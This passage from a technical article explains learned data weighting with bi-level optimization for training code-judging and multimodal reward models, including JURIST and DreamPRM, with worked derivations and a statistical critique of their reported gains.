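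A good classifier can also identify the source from details that don't affect which program is correct, such as a date in the problem text or a different style of comments. It is therefore worth running the test several times on different inputs. A classifier given only the problems measures the task mismatch, and one given only the programs measures the trajectory mismatch. In each case, the classifier will score well by recognising problems unless all the pairs from one problem are on the same side of the split between its training and test data.

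The check also misses differences in labels, because it compares only inputs. If the unit tests in the meta set are less strict than those in use, the two sets could be indistinguishable by this check even though the same program would be labeled correct in one and incorrect in the other.

### How sampling error limits a small set

If a group makes up a share $p$ of the expected test, its share in a random meta set of $n$ problems has a standard error of

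$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The right $n$ is the number of distinct problems, because pairs from the same problem share its difficulty and source. Qin and colleagues report 442 pairs from the two strong policy models. If each pair combines a passing and a failing program from one model's four candidates for a problem, and Qin and colleagues used every such pair, the 442 pairs come from 111 to 147 groups of four candidates. There could be even fewer distinct problems, since both models wrote candidates for each one.

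Even if about 120 problems were drawn at random from the test's own distribution, their share of hard problems would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points around 46.6%. The implied weight for hard problems would typically fall between 1.6 and 2.4 instead of at 2.03, and the weight for AtCoder-hard problems between about 2.8 and 4.6. Halving the width of these ranges would take four times as many problems.

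The same arithmetic helps separate chance from a real difference in the JURIST composition. With 120 meta problems and 131 test problems, the gap of 18.7 points in the share of hard problems is about three standard errors, which chance rarely produces. The gap for LeetCode-hard is about one and a half standard errors, and at 6.6% that group would contain only eight meta problems. Its low share could easily be due to chance, but it would still halve the group's implied weight.

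A small set also makes the classifier check less reliable. With 120 held-out samples from each set, the accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a result of 59.4% would be fairly clear evidence of a difference. With 30 from each set, the standard error is 6.5 points, and the check would often miss the same difference. If the classifier fails to tell the sets apart, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are alike, unless both are reasonably large.

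Making the meta set larger usually makes it less like the test. LiveCodeBench gained about 54 problems per month in the meta period. Starting the period three months later would bring the set closer in time to the test but leave only about 160 problems. Perhaps 40 of those would have mixed candidates from any one policy model. Starting earlier would add older and easier problems and remove them from the training pool.

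Reweighting a larger set is often the compromise that loses less information. Applying the weights of 1.67 and 0.74 to 120 problems leaves about as much information as 102 equally weighted ones, a loss of only 15%. The loss grows quickly when a group that is common in the test is rare in the meta set, because a few problems then receive most of the total weight.

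## Using the meta set to weight the training data

Counting how common each kind of problem is in the meta set is enough to produce importance weights. JURIST instead learns its weights while the judge trains, so they also depend on how much the judge can still learn from a sample and whether learning it lowers the loss on the meta set.

### Two nested problems

Write $\phi$ for the judge's parameters, $\alpha_i$ for the data weight of training sample $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_i(\phi)$ for the judge's loss on that sample. Qin and colleagues set up bi-level optimization as one problem inside another. The inner problem, called the lower level, is ordinary training with the weights held fixed:

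$$\phi^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{i \in \text{pool}} \alpha_i\, \mathcal{L}_i(\phi)$$

The outer problem, or upper level, is to find the weights that give the trained judge the lowest loss on the meta set:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \sum_{j \in \text{meta}} \mathcal{L}_j(\phi^*(\alpha))$$

The weights affect the meta loss only through the trained judge, so testing a change of weights requires retraining the judge from scratch. An ordinary training run for JURIST takes 13.26 hours on two A100 GPUs. Trying just three values for each of its six domain weights would take 729 runs, or about 13 months. This kind of search is infeasible with a separate weight for every sample.

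### One look-ahead step

The practical method replaces the fully trained judge with the judge after one more training step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_i$ at the current parameters and $\beta$ is the learning rate, that step is

$$\phi' = \phi - \beta \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i.$$

The meta loss at $\phi'$ takes little compute to evaluate, and it depends on the weights only through this formula. The algorithm moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the meta loss, then takes the next training step with the new weights. The judge and the weights change together, so a single training run is enough.

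If a sample's benefit would appear only after hundreds of training steps, though, weights based on a single step won't reflect it. DreamPRM takes five training steps between weight updates, which captures slightly later effects, but JURIST and DreamPRM-1.5 both take one.

Qin and colleagues trace the look-ahead to Ren and colleagues (2018), who set each sample's weight by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a validation loss. Meta-Weight-Net (2019) introduced a learned function that outputs the weights, for classifiers trained on noisy or imbalanced labels. DOGE (2024) compared gradients for whole domains of text to decide how much of each to use in pretraining a language model.

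### How a weight changes

Only one term in the training step, $\alpha_i g_i$, contains the weight of sample $i$. Raising that weight by a small amount $\delta$ therefore moves $\phi'$ by $-\beta\delta g_i$. If $g_{\text{meta}}$ is the gradient of the meta loss at $\phi'$, the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = \beta\, \langle g_i, g_{\text{meta}} \rangle.$$

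The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the sample's weight rises, because a step that lowers the sample's loss also lowers the meta loss.

Suppose a judge has only two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, and the meta gradient is (−0.8, −0.6). Three training samples have the following gradients:

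| Sample | Gradient | Inner product | Change in meta loss from a step on this sample alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| B | (0, −0.2) | 0.12 | −0.012 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.7 | +0.07 |

A step on sample A moves the parameters by (0.1, 0), which changes the meta loss by −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08. If all three weights start at 1 and the learning rate for the weights is also 1, the update raises A's weight to 1.08, leaves B's almost unchanged at 1.012, and lowers C's to 0.93.

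C gets less weight than A because its gradient points almost directly opposite to the meta gradient. B's direction is reasonably good (its cosine with the meta gradient is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for A), but it gets less weight because its gradient is only a fifth as long as A's.

JURIST uses the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the inner product includes the same scaling. Qin and colleagues treat this scaling as constant within a step and ignore Adam's momentum, so the formula only approximates the real training run.

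### Learning signal and gradient alignment

The difference between B and C can be written into the formula. Many training losses depend on the judge only through a single number per sample, the margin $m_i$, which grows as the judge favours the correct judgment. Write the loss as $f(m_i)$, where $f$ falls as the margin rises, and let $\psi_i = -f'(m_i)$. Then $g_i = -\psi_i \nabla m_i$, and the update becomes

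$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = \beta\, \psi_i\, \langle \nabla m_i, -g_{\text{meta}} \rangle.$$

The factor $\psi_i$, the learning signal, measures how strongly the training objective still pushes on this sample. The inner product, the gradient alignment, is positive if raising the margin on this sample lowers the meta loss. Since the learning signal is never negative, the sign of the alignment determines whether the weight rises or falls, and the learning signal scales the change.

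The form of the learning signal depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of written judgments, one that selects a passing program and one that doesn't. Its margin measures how much more the judge favours the correct judgment than a frozen reference copy does. The loss is $-\log q$, with

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

so $q$ is near 1 when the judge strongly favours the correct judgment. Differentiating the loss gives a learning signal of $1-q$.

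Let $p$ be the probability that the judge selects a passing program. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a right-or-wrong outcome, so in effect it pushes $p$ upward with a strength of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the margin is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then a small change in the margin changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two factors gives a learning signal of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The derivation assumes a large group of judgments with no format errors.

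Both signals vanish on samples the judge has mastered, so easy problems lose weight as they saturate. The signals differ widely on samples the judge gets wrong. At $q = 0.01$ the DPO signal is 0.99, close to its maximum, while at $p = 0.01$ the GRPO signal is only 0.10. This difference matters for mislabeled pairs, which a good judge will seem to get wrong every time. DPO gives such a pair nearly the largest possible signal, so only the alignment can keep its weight down.

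Qin and colleagues measured the learning signal on the training pool for the initial judge, before GRPO training. Out of a maximum of 0.5, it averaged 0.241 on easy problems, 0.338 on medium ones and 0.275 on hard ones. The signal is only 14% higher on hard problems than on easy ones, and based on this factor alone, medium problems should gain the most.

Alignment also favors hard problems. Midway through training, the update raised the weights of 60% of hard samples and 62% of medium ones, but only 45% of easy ones. On average, the product of signal and alignment was 1.48 times as large for hard samples as for easy ones.

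This preference held for meta problems of every difficulty. When the researchers recomputed the ratio with only the easy, only the medium or only the hard meta problems, it stayed between 1.41 and 1.51. At that point in training, hard samples apparently helped the judge more than easy ones did, whatever the difficulty of the problems it judged next. A separate run with only hard problems in the meta set gave a stronger preference, with hard samples aligning 1.7 to 1.8 times as well as easy ones. The difficulty of the meta set may therefore matter more than the first test suggests.

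Alignment should also be higher for training samples whose candidate programs resemble those in the meta set. To check this, the researchers removed the direction common to all the gradients and compared what was left. Cosine similarity was slightly higher, by 0.025 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.040), when the training and meta samples' programs came from the same policy model. The effect of sharing a contest site was 0.019, with an interval that included zero.

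For this comparison, the researchers added DeepSeek programs for the training problems. The actual pool has none, so the weights can at best favour Qwen programs that have a similar effect on training.

### Weights for domains, samples or a small network

With one weight per domain, every sample in a domain pushes on the same number. JURIST gives each domain $k$ a score $u_k$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

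$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}}$$

The weights are then always positive and add up to 1. Let $a_k$ be the sum of signal times alignment over the samples of domain $k$ in the current batch. The update for the score is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}}{\partial u_k} = \beta\, \alpha_k \Big(a_k - \sum_l \alpha_l a_l\Big).$$

The domain weights have a fixed total, so a domain gains weight only if its $a_k$ is above the weighted average. Suppose samples A, B and C are three domains with a weight of one third each. Their average is (0.8 + 0.12 − 0.7)/3 = 0.073, so A and B still gain weight and C loses it. If C's value were 0.3 instead of −0.7, the average would be 0.407, and both B and C would lose weight even though learning from either of them lowers the meta loss.

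Because $a_k$ is a sum, a domain with more samples in the batch gets a larger weight update, up or down. This puts small domains at a disadvantage, but hard AtCoder problems, only 9.3% of the JURIST pool, were still among the domains that gained weight during training.

Alignment probably explains that gain. The learning signal for an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge was 0.146 on hard AtCoder problems, about half the 0.296 on hard LeetCode problems. Qin and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for the small judge.

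DreamPRM gives each of its 15 datasets a weight that starts at 1. The final weights ranged from 0.55 to 1.49. One of the lowest went to AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, some of which a model can answer without looking at the picture. One of the highest went to M3CoT, which requires several steps of reasoning from text and image together.

Within AI2D, however, there are also questions that do need the picture, and a single weight for the dataset lowers their influence just as much. Cao and Xie therefore moved to weights for individual samples in DreamPRM-1.5, and JURIST offers the same options:

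| Type of weight | Numbers to learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain weights | One per domain | All samples in a domain count equally |
| Table of sample weights | One per sample | A weight gets direct feedback only when its sample comes up |
| Small network | A fixed number, whatever the size of the pool | Samples with the same input get the same weight |

Every JURIST domain contains programs by both Qwen models, so domain weights can't favour one model's programs over the other's. They can correct the mix of problems but do almost nothing about trajectory mismatch. A table of sample weights can also weight the two models' programs differently.

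The network in JURIST has two hidden layers of ten units, and its only input is the judge's current loss on the sample. It can capture the learning signal by learning to give little weight to samples with a very low loss, but it can't distinguish a useful hard problem from a mislabeled sample with the same high loss, because the two differ only in alignment.

The network in DreamPRM-1.5 may take only two numbers as input. Cao and Xie describe the input as the reward model's final hidden representation, which would normally be hundreds of numbers. But they count 41 parameters for a network with ten hidden units, and a standard network with a single hidden layer would have that many only if it had two inputs. Their counts for 30 and 50 hidden units also imply two inputs.

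In Cao and Xie's training runs, the weights in the table started near 1, spread out between 0 and 2, and settled after about 60% of training. The network assigned large weights early, then shrank nearly all of them toward 0 as the meta loss fell. Under plain gradient descent, shrinking every weight by the same factor is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, and they compare the network to a "loss scheduler". Softmax weights can't all shrink like this because their total is fixed.

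None of the three types of weights is best in every setting. Domain weights gave the most accurate judge when Qin and colleagues trained with GRPO, but sample weights did better in DreamPRM-1.5.

### Computing the update

The judge in JURIST has millions of trainable parameters, so computing and storing a separate gradient for every sample would be slow. A finite difference avoids this. Shift the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ along the meta gradient, then the same distance the other way, and compare the sample's loss at the two points:

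$$\langle g_i, g_{\text{meta}} \rangle \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}_i(\phi + \epsilon\, g_{\text{meta}}) - \mathcal{L}_i(\phi - \epsilon\, g_{\text{meta}})}{2\epsilon}$$

For sample A with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first shift raises the loss by 0.008 and the second lowers it by 0.008. The difference is 0.016, and dividing by 0.02 gives 0.8, the inner product from the table.

When the upper level learns something other than plain weights, such as the parameters of a network, the exact update contains a mixed second derivative of the training loss. The same trick then compares gradients, rather than losses, at the two shifted points. FunPRM takes the trick from DARTS (2019), a method for designing neural networks automatically. JURIST, DreamPRM and DreamPRM-1.5 use Betty, a software library for nested optimization problems.

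With this shortcut, bi-level training of JURIST took 15.96 hours, 20.36% longer than training without learned weights. The trained judge needs neither the weights nor the meta set, so learning the weights adds no compute to program selection. Training DreamPRM-1.5 took about 72 hours on one A100 for 150,000 iterations.

### Why training can diverge

When every sample has its own weight, nothing in the update stops a weight from becoming negative. If C's gradient and the meta gradient stayed the same, C's weight would fall by 0.07 at each update and drop below zero after 15 updates. Training would then raise the loss on C, and nothing limits how high that loss can go.

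Cao and Xie report that their first attempts at learning sample weights often diverged or oscillated. They blame a mismatch between the speeds at which the weights and the reward model change, and they show how the behaviour varies with the size of the training pool. They ran these tests with the MMMU validation set split into a meta half and a test half, for 50,000 iterations each:

| Training samples | Table: behaviour | Table: accuracy | Network: behaviour | Network: accuracy |
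|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Weights settle too early, training loss oscillates | 82.4% | Training loss unstable, weights hardly change | 80.9% |
| 10,000 | Losses fall smoothly, weights spread out | 83.8% | Losses fall, weights hardly change | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | Weights hardly change | 81.2% | Weights spread out | 83.6% |

How often each sample comes up explains the results in the table of weights. If each iteration uses one sample, each sample comes up about 50 times in a pool of 1,000 and five times in a pool of 10,000, while about half the samples in a pool of 100,000 never come up. The weights can change faster than the reward model learns in the smallest pool and barely move from their starting values in the largest.

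Counting doesn't explain the network's behaviour, because its few parameters change at every iteration regardless of the pool's size. Perhaps the reward model memorises a small pool so quickly that little learning signal is left to change the weights.

The accuracies are weaker evidence than the loss curves. The test half has 450 questions, so the gap between 82.4% and 83.8% is about six questions. Changing the pool size also changes how much the reward model can learn, apart from any effect on the weights.

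Cao and Xie settled on three remedies:

- **Matched update speeds.** They chose the pool size at which the weights and the reward model progressed together, about 10,000 samples for the table and 100,000 for the network.
- **A warm start.** Before learning any weights, they fine-tuned the reward model on 20,000 examples, so that it reliably answered with a plus or a minus for each step. (They call this "cold-start initialization".)
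- **Bounded weights.** They clipped the weights in the table to the range from 0 to 2. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which keeps it in the same range.

Without the warm start, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the table and 1.7 for the network. This is plausibly because the gradients of a model that hasn't learned the answer format are mostly about format, so the first weight updates would favor samples that teach it. JURIST also begins with a supervised round before GRPO. Cao and Xie did not test the bounds separately, but the example of sample C suggests that some lower limit is essential, and the softmax provides one in JURIST's domain version.

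### Newer solvers

The look-ahead method needs a derivative through a training step. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, avoid this by adding the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\, \mathcal{L}_i(\phi)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training samples, the weights come from a softmax, and $\gamma$ is a penalty that keeps the model close to a minimum of the weighted training loss. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the model and one on the weights, and it needs only first derivatives. For a single-layer transformer, Xiao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm gets within a chosen distance of the best possible solution in finite time.

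The model now trains on the meta set directly, and the weights follow a different rule. Differentiating the sum shows that a sample gains weight when its loss is below the weighted average. This suits the method's original purpose of filtering harmful or poor responses out of fine-tuning data. A bad response conflicts with the trusted data, so its loss stays high and its weight falls. In a pool like JURIST's, the same rule would tend to favour easy problems that the judge has already mastered, which is the opposite of what the learning signal does.

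When a question and its response share one weight, lowering the weight of a bad response also removes a question that may be valuable. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues keep the question and have the current model write new responses to it. Solving the nested problem again for each new response would be too slow, so they derive a formula that gives the weight directly.

Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, consider the case in which the training loss is unavailable, for instance because training happens inside a closed system. Their method, LeGo-BiO, changes one data weight at a time, obtains the resulting model, and divides the change in the model's parameters by the change in the weight. This estimates how the trained parameters depend on that weight. By the chain rule, combining this estimate with the known gradient of the meta loss with respect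 to the parameters gives an estimate of how the meta loss depends on the weight.

In experiments that included data weighting for language models, LeGo-BiO was competitive with methods that use the training loss, which it does not. But each round requires one trained model per weight, plus one more. JURIST's six domains would require seven models, though these can be approximate. Weighting each sample separately would require thousands. The method also needs access to the trained parameters, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only a model's answers.

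### Correcting labels instead of weights

The look-ahead step can change labels instead of weights. In FunPRM, Zhang and colleagues use it with the meta set of finished programs to correct the noisy Monte Carlo labels.

The algorithm adds an adjustable correction to each noisy label, keeping the sum between 0 and 1. The reward model takes one training step on the corrected labels. The algorithm then measures the reward model's loss on the finished programs and changes the corrections in the direction that lowers this loss.

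The derivation follows the one for weights. Suppose the training loss is the squared error $(s_i - r_i)^2$, where $s_i$ is the model's score for an unfinished program and $r_i$ is its corrected label. Raising $r_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves the parameters after the step by $2\beta\delta\nabla s_i$, so

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}}{\partial r_i} = 2\beta\, \langle \nabla s_i, -g_{\text{meta}} \rangle.$$

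An unfinished program's label rises if giving that program a higher score would make the reward model's scores for finished programs more accurate. Suppose a correct helper function has a label of 0.25 because the completing model rarely managed to write the rest of the program. If finished programs with similar functions usually pass their tests but the reward model scores them too low, the update raises the label.

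Unlike the update for a weight, this formula contains no learning signal, so a label keeps changing even when the reward model already predicts it perfectly. This is useful if the model has learned a wrong label. However, the method adjusts labels to help predict the results of finished programs, and the adjusted labels may not be correct for the unfinished ones. Zhang and colleagues store the corrections in a table, one per label, because they expect a network to overfit on the small datasets available for code.

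For each of the 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February 2025 onward, FunPRM chose one of eight programs written by o4-mini (high). It solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% for o4-mini alone, a gain of five problems. Little of this gain comes from the label correction, since the same reward model trained on uncorrected labels solved 80.2%, one problem fewer. An ordinary outcome reward model, trained only on finished programs, reached 79.4%, so most of the gain comes from having a trained reward model choose among the candidates.

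## Whether weighting beats simpler uses of the same data

A developer who has a training pool and a meta set can learn weights or, more simply, train on the pool alone, the meta set alone, or both combined. Qin and colleagues tried all of these, along with two other ways of using the data, with the same small judge. The table gives average accuracy over ten evaluation runs on the LiveCodeBench test problems, with candidates from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a policy model from December 2025. The last column converts each shortfall on hard problems into a number of problems out of 61.

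| Use of the data | All problems | Hard problems | Hard problems behind learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool only | 83.36% | 69.02% | 1.6 |
| Meta set only | 82.14% | 66.72% | 3.0 |
| Both sets pooled | 82.82% | 67.70% | 2.4 |
| Supervised training on strong models' candidates | 82.06% | 65.90% | 3.5 |
| Pool filtered to match the meta set | 82.21% | 66.88% | 2.9 |
| Learned domain weights | 84.73% | 71.64% | – |

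After the supervised warm-up, the judge scored 67.2% on hard problems over five evaluation runs. All six training runs start from this judge. Four of the alternatives end within 1.3 points of that score, a difference of less than one problem, so they produced no measurable improvement on hard problems. Training on the pool alone gained about one problem, and learned weights gained nearly three.

### Why the alternatives may fall short

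The meta set is probably too small to train on. If it consists of the 442 pairs from the strong models' candidates, a run of 20,000 iterations with one pair per iteration goes through the set about 45 times. The judge can memorise the pairs long before the run ends, and under GRPO a pair that the judge always gets right provides almost no learning signal.

Pooling adds these few pairs to a larger pool and counts them all equally, so it should give about the same result as the pool alone. The pooled judge did 1.3 points worse on hard problems, a difference of less than one problem. A stronger version would repeat the meta pairs until they counted as much as the pool, or train on the pool first and the meta set afterwards. Qin and colleagues report neither, and both would take less compute than learning weights.

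Xiao and colleagues prove that bi-level selection beats pooling under certain conditions. They write the pooled objective as

$$\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}}(\phi) + (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\phi),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total weight that goes to the pool. Let $\Delta_{\text{pool}}$ be the average pool loss of the model that is best on the meta set (if several are equally good, the one with the lowest pool loss). Let $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ be the extra meta loss of the model that is best on the pool, chosen in the same way. Pooling then gives a higher meta loss than bi-level selection whenever

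$$\rho > \frac{\Delta_{\text{meta}}}{\Delta_{\text{pool}} + \Delta_{\text{meta}}}.$$

If $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.4, pooling loses once the pool has more than 20% of the weight.

The theorem doesn't fit JURIST well, because it assumes that no model can be optimal on both sets. That is realistic for the pools Xiao and colleagues had in mind, which contain harmful or wrong responses. But the labels in the JURIST pool come from unit tests and are mostly right, so a perfect judge would be optimal on both sets. The theorem also compares losses on the meta set itself, where training directly on the meta set would do just as well. It therefore can't explain why learned weights beat training on the meta set, since that depends on how well the judge does on new problems.

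The supervised run changed both the data and the training method. It used all 442 pairs and trained the judge to output the correct selection, instead of rewarding correct judgments that it wrote itself. It scored within a point of GRPO on the meta set, so the choice of method probably mattered little with so few pairs.

The domain filter drops samples at random until the rest have the same mix of domains as the meta set. Hard AtCoder problems limit how much the filter can keep, because they make up 9.3% of the pool and 21.3% of the meta set. Keeping all of them and dropping enough of the others to match the mix leaves about 9.3/21.3 = 44% of the pool, close to the 42.7% that Qin and colleagues report. The filter cuts hard LeetCode problems, which are rare in the meta set, most heavily. It keeps only about one in five of them, although the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge had its strongest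 learning signal on them.

The filter's poor result could therefore come from a bad mix or from having less than half the data. Training on a random 42.7% of the pool would separate the two explanations. Another useful comparison would keep the whole pool and fix the weights at the ratio of meta share to pool share, which corrects the mix without discarding anything.

Qin and colleagues tested one set of fixed weights, with each domain's weight inversely proportional to its size. All six domains then count equally, which raises the share of hard problems from 23% to 33%. Averaged over four policy models in a single evaluation run, the judge with these weights scored 56.5% overall and 36.9% on hard problems, compared with 58.0% and 38.9% with learned weights. Inverse-frequency weighting favours any domain that is rare in the training pool. Hard AtCoder problems are rare there and common in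 the test, but the same rule would also favour a small domain of easy problems.

### How much of the gain could be luck

Weighting improves on plain training on the pool by 1.37 points overall, or 1.8 of the 131 problems. Nearly all of this gain comes from hard problems, where weighting adds 2.62 points, or 1.6 problems. Qin and colleagues pair the two judges' results by random seed and find both gains significant. The overall gain has a p-value of 0.027 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 2.55 points, and the gain on hard problems has a p-value of 0.008 and an interval of 0.86 to 4.39 points.

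These p-values reflect only the randomness in how the judges sample text during evaluation, because the trained judges and the problems stay the same across seeds. The test therefore measures whether these two judges differ on these 131 problems, and with enough seeds even a tiny difference would become significant. A second training run of the same method might produce a better or worse judge, and the other judge might do better on problems from a different three months of contests.

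A paired test over problems would cover the second risk. For each problem $i$, take the share of the ten runs in which the weighted judge picked a passing program, and subtract the same share for the unweighted judge. Call the difference $d_i$. The average difference and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{131}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{131}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because problems that both judges always get right contribute a difference of zero.

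The result depends on how the gain is spread over the problems, and the published averages don't show that. Two invented cases both give a total gain of 1.8 problems:

| Invented case | Standard error of the total | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 problems improve by 0.2 each, 6 get worse by 0.2 | 0.9 problems | 2.0 |
| 4 problems improve by 0.9 each, 2 get worse by 0.9 | 2.2 problems | 0.8 |

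The first case is borderline significant, and the second is well within the range of chance. A test set would need about 750 problems to detect a gain the size of the second. Qin and colleagues could run this test on their existing results without new training. To account for random variation between training runs, they would have to train each version several times.

Their experiments with other training objectives give some evidence on this. They trained a different judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with DPO and two related methods. KTO learns from single judgments marked as good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training so that it needs no reference model. The table gives accuracy on hard problems from one evaluation run each:

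| Weights | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| One per domain | 67.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Table with one per sample | 65.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Small network | 68.9% | 68.9% | 67.2% |

One hard problem is worth 1.6 points, so the gains range from zero to three problems. None of these gains would be statistically significant on its own in a test across problems. Even if a weighted judge won three problems and lost none, three flips of a fair coin would all land the same way a quarter of the time.

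Taken together, the runs are more convincing. Under each of the three objectives and GRPO, one unweighted judge was compared with three weighted ones, and it always scored lowest on hard problems, though in one case it tied for lowest. If weighting made no difference, that would happen about once in 128 attempts. This calculation accounts for luck in training, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold on other problems. It also assumes that the researchers tuned the unweighted judges as carefully as the weighted ones.

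The most quoted JURIST result slightly overstates the judge's performance. Qin and colleagues report that the judge matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, at 73.8%, for $0.23 per evaluation run instead of $106.48. Both scores come from a single run, and the judge averages 71.6% over ten runs, about one problem lower. Sonnet also scored higher on the full set of 131 problems, 86.3% against 84.7%, a difference of two problems. This is still a good result for a judge that costs over 400 times less.

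On BigCodeBench, the judge scored 35.9%, compared with 35.2% for the Skywork process reward model, a difference of one task out of 148. Qin and colleagues don't report an unweighted judge there, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights helped.

### DreamPRM and the choice of meta loss

Cao and colleagues tested learned weights on larger benchmarks whose questions combine text and images. They used reward models to choose among eight answers by InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO, a model from late 2024. The 2025 results include two reward models trained on filtered data. The filter for CaR-PRM groups similar questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones, while the filter for s1-PRM selects responses for difficulty, quality and diversity. The last column is a plain average of the five scores.

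| Method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MM-Vet | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Majority vote | 56.4 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| PRM on all data, no weights | 54.2 | 67.2 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 52.3 |
| s1-PRM | 57.1 | 65.8 | 20.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 52.7 |
| CaR-PRM | 54.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 53.0 |
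| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |
| DreamPRM without bi-level optimisation | 55.0 | 65.4 | 19.9 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 52.1 |
| DreamPRM without the aggregation loss | 56.3 | 66.1 | 20.1 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 52.4 |

DreamPRM raised accuracy on MathVista from 65.4% to 68.9%, but a reward model without weights reached 67.2%. Across the five benchmarks, weighting added an average of 2.1 points over the unweighted reward model and 1.4 points over the better of the two filters.

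Removing bi-level optimisation, and with it the learned weights, should leave an ordinary process reward model (PRM). But this version scored lower than the unweighted PRM on three benchmarks and higher on two, with differences of up to 2.3 points. Cao and colleagues don't define the version or explain the gap. Its scores on MathVista and MMStar are identical to those of a single answer without a reward model, which could be a coincidence or a mistake in the table. If the two versions are the same method trained twice, random variation between training runs can change a score about as much as the weights do.

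The aggregation loss is the part of DreamPRM that makes the meta set resemble the reward model's actual task. The reward model gives each step $i$ of an answer a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and DreamPRM combines the scores as

$$A = \sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

It picks the answer with the highest $A$. The meta loss converts the same $A$ to a probability and compares it with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For step scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the odds are 4, 1 and 9. Their product is 36, which gives a probability of 36/37, or 0.97. If the answer is wrong, the loss is high, and the update lowers the weights of the training data that produced those scores.

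Without the aggregation loss, DreamPRM still learned weights but averaged 52.4%, about the same as the unweighted PRM. In this experiment, learning weights helped only when the meta loss measured performance on the task the reward model is used for. JURIST meets this condition more directly, because its judge does the same task in training, on the meta set and in the test.

### DreamPRM-1.5 and weights for single samples

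The largest reported gain comes from Cao and Xie, who gave each sample its own weight. In September 2025 they used GPT-5-mini to write eight answers to each of the 900 MMMU validation questions and compared several ways of choosing one:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0% |
| Majority vote | 81.4% |
| Reward model, no data selection | 79.1% |
| Reward model, s1 selection | 80.2% |
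| VisualPRM | 80.5% |
| DreamPRM | 81.2% |
| DreamPRM-1.5, small network | 83.6% |
| DreamPRM-1.5, table of weights | 84.6% |

The reward model trained without selection did worse than a single answer, and only DreamPRM-1.5 beat a majority vote, which needs no training. The gap between no selection and the table of weights is 5.5 points, or about 50 questions. If the two reward models gave different results on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about one point, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap.

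Tuning may explain a little of it, because Cao and Xie chose their settings on halves of the same 900 questions. Those tests also included domain weights. With 100,000 training samples, domain weights reached 80.9%, the table of weights 81.2%, and the small network 83.6%. The table was therefore hardly better than domain weights when the pool was the same size.

The two papers also both test InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO on WeMath, MathVista, MathVision and MMStar. DreamPRM averages 52.7% on these four benchmarks, the DreamPRM-1.5 table 52.4% and its network 52.5%, so sample weights show no advantage over domain weights here, unlike on MMMU. Sample weights may help most when the meta set closely matches the test, as it does for MMMU, because they have more freedom to fit the meta set. Cao and Xie also report average gains of 2.3 to 4.2 points across five benchmarks and three policy models, but they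 measure these against a single answer, so the figures include any gain an unweighted reward model would also have produced.

### A test with a known mixture

None of these experiments can check whether the weights are right, because nobody knows the right weights for a pool of contest problems. In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) built two small tasks where the right weights are roughly known. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on two sources of instruction data, one clean and one deliberately corrupted, so the clean source should get all the weight. In the second, the sources were Chinese and English, and the validation and test data were 60% Chinese.

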